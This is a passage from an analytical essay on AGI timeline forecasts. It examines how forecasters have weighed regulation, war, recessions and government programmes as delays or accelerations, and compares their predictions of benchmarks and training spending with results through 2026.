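Of these, only the first would clearly slow AI down. A company can report a training run and still continue it, and the treaty would make a slowdown easier to verify but wouldn't require one. The participants thought voluntary restraint was more likely, giving a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constraining development or deployment before 2027. However, a commitment to constrain only deployment might not delay AGI.

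The participants gave the US a 30% chance of limiting computing power by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance if it didn't. Metaculus defined such a catastrophe as any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state, cabinet member or similarly senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, even if nobody died. The participants gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2030.

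These forecasts fit the 15% for 2027 only if the participants put the chance of a catastrophe by 2025 at 25% or less. If c is that chance, the overall chance of limits by 2025 is 10% + 20% × c, which can't be higher than the 15% chance by 2027. At exactly 25%, there would be no chance left of new limits in 2026 or 2027. Perhaps the two questions covered slightly different restrictions, or different people answered them.

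#### From the chance of a law to its effect

The workshop came closest to measuring the effect of regulation when it asked about self-improving AI agents. Programs such as Auto-GPT had recently begun to call a language model repeatedly to carry out longer tasks. Participants gave a 90% chance that such agents would improve their own surrounding software in a self-reinforcing way if nobody intervened. Their estimate fell to 67% if the law restricted the APIs that programs use to call the models, and to 60% if export controls also made it illegal for Americans to release the most powerful language models openly.

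A cut of 23 percentage points is large, but the participants gave the API restrictions only a 7% chance of existing by 2027. The overall chance of self-improvement is therefore

0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% = 88.4%

The possibility of this law lowers the forecast by less than two points. The possibility of both policies together, which had a 5% chance, lowers it by about the same amount. Regulation can have a strong effect if it is enacted and still barely change the overall forecast, which might explain why a forecaster would leave it out of a short rationale. This limited kind of self-improvement is also still a long way from AGI.

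The participants also considered how the same law might both slow AI and speed it up. They thought limits on computing power would keep the top companies from pulling ahead, leaving more companies near the front. Their estimate of the chance that more than ten companies would be near the front in 2030 rose from 51% to 68%. More competitors could intensify the race, but the group that studied the question agreed that the limits would probably slow AI more than the race would speed it up. The group didn't estimate either effect in months or years.

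#### Who builds it, and how fast

The participants gave a 70% chance that a for-profit company would build the first transformative AI, which they defined as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They divided most of the other 30% fairly equally among non-profit companies, government projects and nationalised companies. The last two add up to roughly 20% for some form of state control, which is not necessarily the chance of state mobilization.

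But the question was about who builds the AI. A government could pay for the power stations, lend the land and order half the output, and a for-profit company could still build the first transformative AI. The 70% therefore includes many scenarios in which the state speeds AI up. State control could also slow AI down, if officials nationalised a company because its models frightened them. Or a government might take over a project only when it was about to succeed, so that state control would coincide with early AGI without having caused it.

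To estimate an effect on speed from the 20%, the workshop would have needed to ask when transformative AI would arrive under each type of builder. Even then, the answers would mix up cause and effect. If AGI takes until 2060, governments will have had decades to nationalise an AI developer, so a forecaster could reasonably give state projects later dates while believing that they work faster.

### What AI 2027 left out of its models

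The AI Futures Project, a research group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a set of forecasts. One of these, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman coder is narrower than AGI, but the forecasters expected it to speed up AI research considerably. Eli Lifland also co-founded Samotsvety and compiled its 2022 forecast.

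The forecasters used two models. One extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimates when AI will match the best humans on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds time for the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases. Both models assume no large-scale catastrophe (such as a pandemic or nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no major disruption to supply chains. The forecasters then adjusted their results for influences outside the models, including geopolitics and macroeconomics. The table gives their median dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the combined view of three professional forecasters.

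| Forecaster | Task-length model | Benchmark model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 | 2033 |

Every adjustment makes the date later, by one or two years if the benchmark model is the starting point. This is probably an upper limit on the net effect of war, regulation, recession and anything that might speed AI up, because the forecasters were also adjusting for the chance that their models were wrong. In AI Futures (2025), a post about the group's next model, Lifland recalled moving the forecast for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 because of "unknown unknowns", and was glad of the change because the model did turn out to be too fast. Politics and economics may account for only a few months of that change.

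Jurkovic's full range of dates is also hard to explain by outside delays alone. The benchmark model gave a 90% chance of a superhuman coder by 2044. Jurkovic's adjustment made that date earlier, 2040, but made the median a year later. Adding only the risk of wars and bans should have made both dates later. The 90% date probably became earlier because Jurkovic also took into account the task-length model, which reached 90% by 2033.

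The benchmark model includes one economic limit. It assumes that growth in computing power halves from 2029 because companies will struggle to keep increasing their training spending. Like the XPT teams' arguments about training budgets, this limit doesn't count as a downturn.

Everything on the list of exclusions would slow AI down. Lifland and Jurkovic didn't say whether the models also excluded a government crash programme, although the *AI 2027* scenario has China consolidating its AI companies into a national effort. They may have thought a crash programme would make little difference to a milestone so close. *AI 2027*'s notes on a role-playing exercise that starts with a superhuman coder describe major government intervention as unlikely before somebody has built an automated research engineer. A superhuman coder can also exist entirely inside one company, with no customers and no licence,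 whereas AGI as LEAP defines it has to be on sale.

### From "all things considered" to "as fast as technically feasible"

In December 2025, Lifland again adjusted a model's output, moving the median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. The main reasons were unknown flaws in the model and the possibility that AI would run short of training data. The group had also changed how it modelled the automation of AI research, which had a larger effect than Lifland's adjustment and accounted for most of a three-to-five-year shift in its median since *AI 2027*.

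By April 2026, the forecasts had moved earlier again. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland cited faster growth in METR's task lengths and the impressive work coding agents were doing in practice.

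Later that year, the group explained that readers should not have inferred much about politics from its earlier adjustments. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group had never been very clear about whether it was forecasting when milestones would really happen or when they would happen if nothing held AI back. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had been assuming there would be none.

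AI Futures now makes all its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are. The choice makes sense, because a government deciding whether to regulate needs to know what would happen if it didn't, and a forecast that already includes a 30% chance of regulation doesn't show that. But the forecasts are no longer predictions of when a milestone will arrive. One member of the group reduced the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to account for technical problems and unknowns. To get the real-world chance, a reader still has to subtract something for war, laws and recessions.

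If a forecast already assumes the greatest feasible speed, a war can also make the true date later but can hardly make it earlier. It's unclear how far this applies, because the group's example is that governments don't intervene to slow AI, and it doesn't mention a wartime budget for building more chips.

### FutureSearch and government intervention

Of these forecasters, only FutureSearch named government intervention as a main reason for its date. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says its team had expected superhuman coders later than *AI 2027* did because of bottlenecks in research, commercial incentives at the leading companies, and government intervention. One might conclude that intervention accounted for a third of the gap between FutureSearch's 2033 and Lifland's 2030 or Jurkovic's 2028.

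The 2025 figures suggest that government intervention would cause much less delay. In the benchmark model, which assumes that governments don't slow AI down, FutureSearch's forecast was already four or five years later than the others because of its technical estimates. For example, FutureSearch allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without outside feedback, whereas Lifland allowed six and Jurkovic three (all measured at the 2024 pace of progress). It allowed 11 months for complex codebases, while the others each allowed three. FutureSearch then added one year for everything outside the model, including government action, as did Jurkovic. Unless the forecasters also considered politics in their technical estimates, intervention accounted for at most about a year of delay, and probably less because the adjustment covered other factors too.

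In April 2026 the FutureSearch forecaster who wrote the update moved the median from 2032 to 2031. The 2032 figure seems to be the model's, since the adjusted median was 2033. By then the US government had been in open conflict with Anthropic. The forecaster thought the predicted friction, bottlenecks and commercial distractions all seemed "very real", but questioned whether they would "really slow down development that much".

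The same update treats China's apparent absence from events as evidence against it playing a major role. AI Futures noted in 2026 that China had probably not yet consolidated its AI projects as forecast in the scenario. Neither group estimated how much earlier AGI would come if China did.

### Forecasts with everything inside

Unlike AI Futures, forecasters answering the long-running Metaculus question on AGI have to allow for any war or ban they expect, because they are predicting when a system will pass a four-part test, which includes robotic abilities. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses, and in February 2026 the forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier.

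A single median date doesn't show how much each reason contributed to it. One forecaster might expect AGI in 2030 unless a war over Taiwan delays it, another might expect peace but slow research, and both could give the same median. Two conditional forecasts from each, one assuming a war by 2030 and the other assuming none, would distinguish them, and the gap between each forecaster's two dates would estimate the war's effect in years. Part of that gap might reflect other features of a world in which a war happens, though, as with the conditional forecasts in FRI's project on AI risk.

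The table lists effect sizes that forecasters have published or that follow from their figures. They measure different things over different periods, so they can't be added up. The table has no estimates of how much anything would speed up AGI.

| Factor | Direction | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Delay | 30% chance of pushing transformative AGI past 2043 | Sanders and Allyn-Feuer |
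| War | Delay | 30% chance of the same | Sanders and Allyn-Feuer |
| Delay caused by AI; pandemics | Delay | 10% chance each | Sanders and Allyn-Feuer |
| Severe depression | Delay | 5% chance | Sanders and Allyn-Feuer |
| Trouble over Taiwan | Delay | Takes about 17% off the chance of AGI by 2030, on the likeliest reading | Samotsvety |
| API restrictions | Delay | Cut the chance of self-improving agents from 90% to 67%, but only 7% likely by 2027 | Metaculus |
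| Limits on computing power | Delay, partly offset by racing | 15% likely by 2027; no estimate of the delay | Metaculus |
| State-run project | Unclear | About 20% likely to build the first transformative AI; no estimate of speed | Metaculus |
| Everything outside the models, including model error | Net delay | One to two years | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Government intervention | Delay | At most about a year, judging by the 2025 adjustment | FutureSearch |

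## Why are more delays than accelerations named?

Forecasters have estimated how far wars, laws and depressions could set AGI back, but almost nobody has published an estimate of how far a government programme or an arms race could bring it forward. Forecasters' written reasons also focus more on delays. The XPT extracts contain seven clear mentions of delays and three of accelerations. LEAP's summaries are more even, with two clear delays and three clear accelerations, though more panelists seem to have cited the delays.

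Six explanations could account for the imbalance. More than one could be true, but where we would expect to find delays and accelerations depends on which ones are.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Forecasters think shocks slow AI on balance | They give later dates when they assume a shock, even after considering how it might speed AI up |
| The trend already includes racing and heavy investment | People who extrapolate fast growth name few accelerations, and people who expect slow growth name more |
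| A question with a deadline makes people think of obstacles | Questions about a deadline produce more delays than questions about an amount |
| Forecasters or editors file two-way events under delay | Some entries listed as delays turn out to mention faster progress too |
| Editors' categories and choices shape the lists | The published lists lean further towards delay than the forecasters' own words |
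| Base rates favour interruptions | Forecasters name delays with a long record, such as recessions, more than new ones, such as AI laws |

There are too few mentions for a statistical test, but some of these explanations fit the evidence much better than others.

### Shocks that work in both directions

Forecasters may have considered how shocks could both slow AI down and speed it up, and concluded that they mostly slow it down. Samotsvety's footnote on Taiwan fits this, since its estimate is a net figure that already allows for any extra spending on AI in a crisis. The Metaculus workshop likewise expected limits on computing power to slow AI more than the extra competition would speed it up.

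These judgments cover only two shocks, and both would directly reduce the supply of computing power. Someone could agree with Samotsvety about Taiwan and still expect a cold war to speed up AGI.

A forecaster who thinks an event would delay AGI overall could still mention the ways it would speed AGI up, but may leave them out for simplicity. Suppose someone thinks a war would delay AGI by five years through chip shortages and bring it forward by two through military spending. Their forecast becomes three years later, and they may write only that war would delay AGI. An editor could make the same simplification when summarising a rationale that mentions both effects.

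There is little sign that editors listed reasons with both effects only as delays. When team 339 wrote that war might either halt progress or speed it up, Hadshar listed the sentence on both sides. No quoted XPT rationale mentions both effects but appears only under delay. But if forecasters combine the two effects in their heads before writing, readers can't tell from the published text.

### When the race is already in the trend

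In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams describes building a baseline from past data, then asking why it might be wrong and what could shift it. Whether this method produces more delays than accelerations depends on the baseline. If AI spending has grown quickly because companies and countries are racing, a forecaster who extends that growth has already included the race. Naming the race as an acceleration would count it twice, unless the forecaster expects it to intensify. A crash or a ban isn't in the baseline, so the forecaster has to name it separately.

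Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) follow this pattern in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND. They largely assume that current trends in investment, scaling and improvement will continue, though perhaps at varying rates. They also note that AI research has gone through "winters", periods when progress slowed, and name five conditions that could bring another: a technical plateau, computing bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulatory intervention. The last three match the codes for economic downturn, backlash and regulation, but the list doesn't include war.

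The review has no matching list of outside events that could push AI above the current trend. It discusses competition, but mostly to explain what is already happening. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the largest technology companies, which they say invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, may be spending partly because they fear the consequences of a competitor getting there first. They also say that commercial and geopolitical pressure could lead businesses to adopt AGI quickly once it exists.

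The review describes one possible cause of much faster progress. Some researchers expect AI systems to automate AI research, which could create a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks. This is the opposite of a technical plateau, but it isn't an outside factor. Sarma and colleagues come closest to naming a new outside factor that would speed AI up when they discuss the effect of forecasts themselves. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed AI up, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. The review compares this effect to Moore's Law, an observation about progress in computer chips that the industry turned into a shared target.

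Large language models drafted most of the review, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The five conditions are therefore better evidence of what people usually write about AI than of what any particular forecaster believes.

Lifland and Jurkovic's models for *AI 2027* also fit this explanation, since one of them extends a steep trend and every event they list as excluded would slow AI down. The XPT superforecasters don't fit it. They expected spending to grow slowly, so they had plenty of room to name racing as a reason for faster growth, but the extracts contain only two clear mentions of it. LEAP also fits poorly, because some panelists named national security and rivalry with China as reasons for growth even though companies were already spending heavily on AI by 2025.

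### Deadlines and lists of obstacles

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer had to estimate the chance of AGI by 2043, and all five of their outside factors take the form "X doesn't derail progress". A deadline may encourage forecasters to look for what could go wrong, because AGI will arrive in time only if everything necessary goes right.

This effect should depend on the deadline, though. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2040. If the question is whether AGI will arrive by 2050, a delay of more than ten years would change the answer, but an acceleration wouldn't. If the deadline is 2030, only an acceleration could change the answer. Most forecasters are less certain than this, but distant deadlines should still draw attention to delays and near ones to accelerations.

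LEAP's first wave fits this pattern. The question was about progress by 2030, and experts mostly expected something slower than the rapid scenario. The one outside factor in the summary was an acceleration, though FRI's instructions had excluded an obvious delay, rules on the use of AI, from consideration. Samotsvety's forecast doesn't fit, because all eight forecasters put their median date after 2030, but the outside factor they attached to their 2030 forecast was a possible delay.

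In the XPT, five of the seven clear delays came from questions about an amount rather than a deadline: the computing power used in training, the cost of an experiment or the price of chips. Question 51, which had deadlines, produced one delay and one acceleration, both in the same sentence. Team 336 supplied all five of the delays on amounts, so they may show only that one team liked listing obstacles. But they still make it unlikely that deadlines are the main cause of the imbalance.

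#### How a list can change the forecast

A one-sided list could make the forecast itself less accurate. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If you spell out the ways something could happen, people judge it more likely. If you spell out the alternatives, they judge it less likely. Let s(H) be the support a person finds for a hypothesis H and s(A) the support they find for its alternative A. Then

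judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Those three and the new "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but the doctors gave them 69% in total. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

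In the formula, the unnamed diagnoses started with as much support as the two named ones. Naming three of them raised the group's support to about 2.2 times that of the original two (69/31). If a list of wars, recessions and bans had the same effect on someone who gave AGI by 2050 a 50% chance, their forecast would fall to 31%.

The effect on AGI forecasts may well be smaller, since someone who has spent weeks on a question has probably overlooked less than a doctor reading a short case. But forgetting isn't the only cause. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each to judge the chance of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to more than ten years of life. The average probabilities added up to 164%. The physicians knew that patients can die or recover, but each focused too much on the outcome they were asked about.

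Medical students judged either a patient's chance of surviving a hospital stay or the same patient's chance of dying during it. Their average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. This suggests that simply asking whether AGI will arrive by 2050 need not bias forecasters. Bias becomes a risk when they describe one outcome in much more detail than the other.

### What reaches the published lists

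FRI's editing makes the XPT imbalance look larger than it is. The ratio of delays to accelerations is five to one in the list in Hadshar's timelines post, but seven to three in the quotations across all the posts. The timelines post omits team 337's Manhattan-style project, which would speed up AGI, but also team 336's two references to a downturn, which would delay it. The full rationales might be more or less balanced than the extracts.

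Limited time may also affect which reasons forecasters write down. According to *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions, which makes it hard to spend ten hours on any one of them. The XPT had 59. A forecaster in a hurry will probably write down the first reasons that come to mind, and those may be reasons for delay.

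If haste were the main cause of the imbalance, short rationales should be the most one-sided. Rationales from LEAP's experts average 92 words, yet LEAP's summaries are more balanced than the XPT extracts, which came from teams that had months to argue. The comparison is loose because the two projects asked different questions three years apart.

### Counting recessions and imagining megaprojects

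Forecasters can look up how often recessions happen, as one LEAP panelist did to estimate the chance of another by 2030. None of the quoted forecasters used past frequency to estimate the chance of a government crash programme. That would be harder, because they would have to decide which projects count and how many opportunities governments had to start one.

Cotra and members of XPT team 338 used past megaprojects to estimate how much a country might spend, but neither calculated how often such projects occur. So forecasters give a probability for a recession, but team 337 says only that the chance of the public project it describes is "not small".

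Good forecasters are especially likely to look for past cases. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) uses software to analyse explanations from tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The features it covers include comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another started to build a base rate by noting that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017.

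In the larger of two datasets, with 69,263 forecasts, the use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, the highest of any feature, compared with 0.18 in the other dataset. Better forecasters also wrote more about the past and less about the future. These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. The questions were also very different from those about AGI. In the 2019 tournament, they stayed open for 97 days on average, and only 15 of the 399 were about technology.

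A habit of using base rates could explain why superforecasters find delays easier to name. But Karvetski and colleagues also found that better forecasters scored higher on "dialectical complexity", which means weighing competing views against each other and should lead them to consider accelerations too. In the 2019 data, this predicted accuracy better than "elaborative complexity", which means adding more reasons for the same view. A rationale with five delays and no accelerations looks more like elaborative complexity. Forecasters in teams also weighed competing views more than those who worked alone, so the XPT's team debates should have encouraged two-sided rationales.

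The XPT mentions fit the base-rate explanation only weakly. War and recession, which have long historical records, got four clear mentions as causes of delay, compared with three for regulation and public backlash against AI, which had hardly any record in 2022.

Base rates can also mislead forecasters over long periods. Expecting no change usually works for a question that closes in three months. But an event with a 2% chance each year has about a 40% chance of happening within 25 years, and many XPT forecasts looked further ahead than that. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change, covering the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. A national AI programme, like a bomb programme,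 mobilizes people and money around a technology, so specialists might also be better at foreseeing one. The analogy is loose, but it is a reason not to leave that question entirely to superforecasters.

### Is the imbalance a mistake?

The longer list of delays may be accurate, because chip supply and spending can fall much faster than they can grow. A war could stop Taiwan's chip factories within days, but no event could double the supply of chips nearly as quickly. XPT team 339 thought that moving production to the United States might take decades. A credit crisis could also remove a large part of the industry's $300 billion in spending within a year, while doubling it would require more chips, electricity and construction workers. Lifland and Jurkovic already assume in their benchmark model that training budgets will be harder to raise from 2029.

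Wars and rivalries, however, have greatly enlarged research budgets before. Forecasters cite the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme, and Apollo, which grew out of competition with the Soviet Union. A government could also spend far more than a company can afford. Cotra's ceiling for a single training run was roughly $250 billion, whereas Sarma and colleagues put leading runs in early 2026 at between $100 million and $1 billion. Companies may therefore be near their total spending limit while each training run is still at least 250 times cheaper than Cotra's ceiling. A state that took control of existing chips could fund a much larger run without waiting for new factories, though it would have to divert the chips from other uses.

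Naming more delays than accelerations is easier to defend in forecasts for 2030 than in forecasts for 2060. A blockade takes effect almost immediately, whereas power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a government programme that began in 2028 might do little to bring about AGI by 2030 but a great deal by 2040. The XPT superforecasters put advanced AI at 2060, so they had more reason than most to consider such a programme. Their spending forecasts barely allowed for one, though, and if that was because they didn't consider it, they made a mistake.

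### Asking for both lists

FRI could investigate this by randomly splitting a panel in two. One half would explain their forecasts as usual, and the other half would also list events that could delay AGI and events that could speed it up.

This would mainly test the explanation about deadlines. If the usual wording makes people think of obstacles, panelists asked to write both lists should name many more accelerations. That result wouldn't rule out a habit of relying on base rates, because asking for both lists might also push people to look beyond them. If the panelists still named few accelerations, or thought the ones they named would hardly matter, it would be more likely that they really believe shocks slow AI on balance. LEAP's Wave 8 question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040 is close to this design, but it has no comparison group, so its answers can't show what difference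 asking for both makes.

Asking for the lists could also change the forecasts, so FRI should collect each panelist's date first. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AGI, that means comparing a blockade of Taiwan in 2028 with something like a $200 billion federal AI programme that year, rather than with "government support", which would probably seem less likely than it should because it is vague.

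Panelists would also need to say how much racing they assumed when they gave their original date. Otherwise, a short list of accelerations could mean either that they expect no race or that they had already factored one into that date.

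## Have outside events slowed or sped up AI since 2022?

Since 2022, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and training budgets have grown much faster than they expected. Any delay from regulation, war or recession has been too small to slow progress to the pace they forecast. It is harder to say whether these events had any effect, because AI might have improved even faster without them.

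### Forecasts and results

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
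| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives a rough comparison of the two groups. The product is about 0.2% for the experts and about 0.003% for the superforecasters, which is about 65 times smaller. But multiplying assumes the four results are independent, and the same advances in language models probably raised all four scores. If we count the results as a single surprise, the experts did better by a factor of only about 2.5.

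The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' median was 600,000 tonnes, but the actual amount was 10,000 tonnes. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple algorithms, which extended the current trend or assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. So over three years, forecasters gained little by thinking hard about wars and crises, though a single war could have reversed that result. FRI also found no clear relationship between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so these scores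 are weak evidence about whose forecast for 2060 to trust.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH, according to Ajeya Cotra's 2023 Planned Obsolescence post *Language models surprised us*. The actual scores were 68% and 50%. The MATH result depended on a paper that came out one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, which was below the superforecasters' prediction.

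Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on the MATH benchmark than the forecasters did, but he learned from the mistake and made much better predictions for 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

LEAP's experts repeated the error in late 2025. Their median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The improvement in ability was therefore smaller than the rise in the score, but it still came years earlier than forecast.

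#### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

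| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks that AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
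| AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most panelists' but still only a third of the actual score. One reason was that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and Todd wasn't sure this would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

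Forecasters were surprised mostly by what AI can do and how much money it makes. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, only modestly above the 4% most had forecast. The gap between AI's capabilities and its effect on work matters for FRI's labour-substitution definition of AGI, because a high score in mathematics doesn't show that AI can do most jobs.

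Todd says events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Outside disruptions, which the models behind the scenario left out, could explain the slower pace, but the scenario could just as easily have been too fast for technical reasons.

### Training budgets

The XPT forecasters made their largest mistakes about spending. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Hadshar cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022. If that is right, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it.

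Their forecasts for 2030 were also far too low. Both groups expected the most expensive training run to cost about $100–180 million by then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates by the research group Epoch and finds that the cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 came out in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. It has doubled about once a year, while the superforecasters' figures implied a doubling every 8.4 years.

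The debate may have made the experts' forecasts worse. According to a reader of Planned Obsolescence who looked through FRI's full report, the experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

Cotra made the opposite mistake, predicting in 2023 that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. None of the runs in Poleg's chart cost that much, although the chart's estimates are uncertain and cover only some models.

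Computing power has grown faster than spending because chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which needed about as much computing power as GPT-4, used about a thirtieth of that (1.6 × 10²⁵), according to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. 80,000 Hours notes that the XPT superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training compute have already proved wrong.

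In 2022, the teams worried that a war over Taiwan or a global slump would raise the price of computing. By 2023, according to Hadshar, the amount of computing a dollar could buy was outside the superforecasters' 90% range and closer to Cotra's more optimistic figure. Some of the superforecasters' error came from outdated data and differences in how people measure chip prices.

### How many of the XPT's four criteria has AI met?

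AI has in substance met two of the four criteria for "advanced AI". One is answering questions across diverse fields. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, below the expert level of 89.8%, and models have improved a lot since. The other is solving interview-level programming problems, which are much easier than the LiveCodeBench Pro problems that AI can now solve.

The other two, a two-hour adversarial Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*, are unconfirmed. A Turing test of that length needs skilled judges and a system whose developer will let it pose as a human, which most commercial chatbots don't do. Specialised programs mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but the question requires one system to meet all four criteria and to learn the game from no more than 100 hours of play. XPT team 336 warned that developers might not bother to show this. The official date of "advanced AI" may therefore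 depend on when someone runs the tests, and an event that slowed AI research might not change it.

### How would we know that an event had changed the pace?

Each factor has three possible outcomes: the event didn't occur, it occurred without a measurable effect, or it changed the pace of AI. The third is the hardest to establish because it requires estimating how fast AI would have improved without the event.

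Even a fairly large effect could be invisible in the data. Epoch's 90% range for the growth in training compute runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. Over three years, those rates give very different totals:

- at four times a year, 4³ = 64 times as much computing power;
- at six times a year, 6³ = 216 times as much.

The higher total is 3.4 times the lower one. At the central rate of fivefold a year, growth of that size takes about nine months. A law or a shortage could therefore have delayed the growth of training compute by several months since 2023 without pushing the trend outside this range.

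A clear change in the trend would be better evidence, and there has been one: progress has been faster since 2024. Todd names four drivers of AI progress, all technical: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. Rivalry or government support may have helped to pay for this work, but these drivers can explain the change without an outside shock.

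The table applies the three verdicts to the leading AI developers.

| Factor | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation or deliberate slowdown | Reporting rules, export controls, a suspension of access to two models | Occurred without measurable effect |
| War over Taiwan | Military drills, but no invasion or blockade | Did not occur |
| Economic downturn | A fall in technology shares in 2022, but no collapse in AI spending | Mild version occurred without measurable effect |
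| Public backlash | A strike, local opposition to data centres | Occurred without measurable effect |
| State mobilization | Subsidies for chip factories, federal land for data centres | Modest version occurred without measurable effect |
| Crisis-driven investment | No clear case | Did not occur |
| Geopolitical racing | Open rivalry between the US and China | Occurred; size of effect unknown |

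### Regulation

The US restriction on exporting advanced AI chips to China is the rule most likely to have changed the pace of AI somewhere. The US introduced it in October 2022, while the XPT forecasters could still revise their answers. It has probably slowed Chinese developers, who would otherwise have bought more of the best chips. But American companies train most of the leading models, and the restriction may have left more chips for them. A forecaster who expected it to delay AGI would have to believe that a Chinese company would otherwise have built AGI first, or that Chinese research would have helped developers elsewhere.

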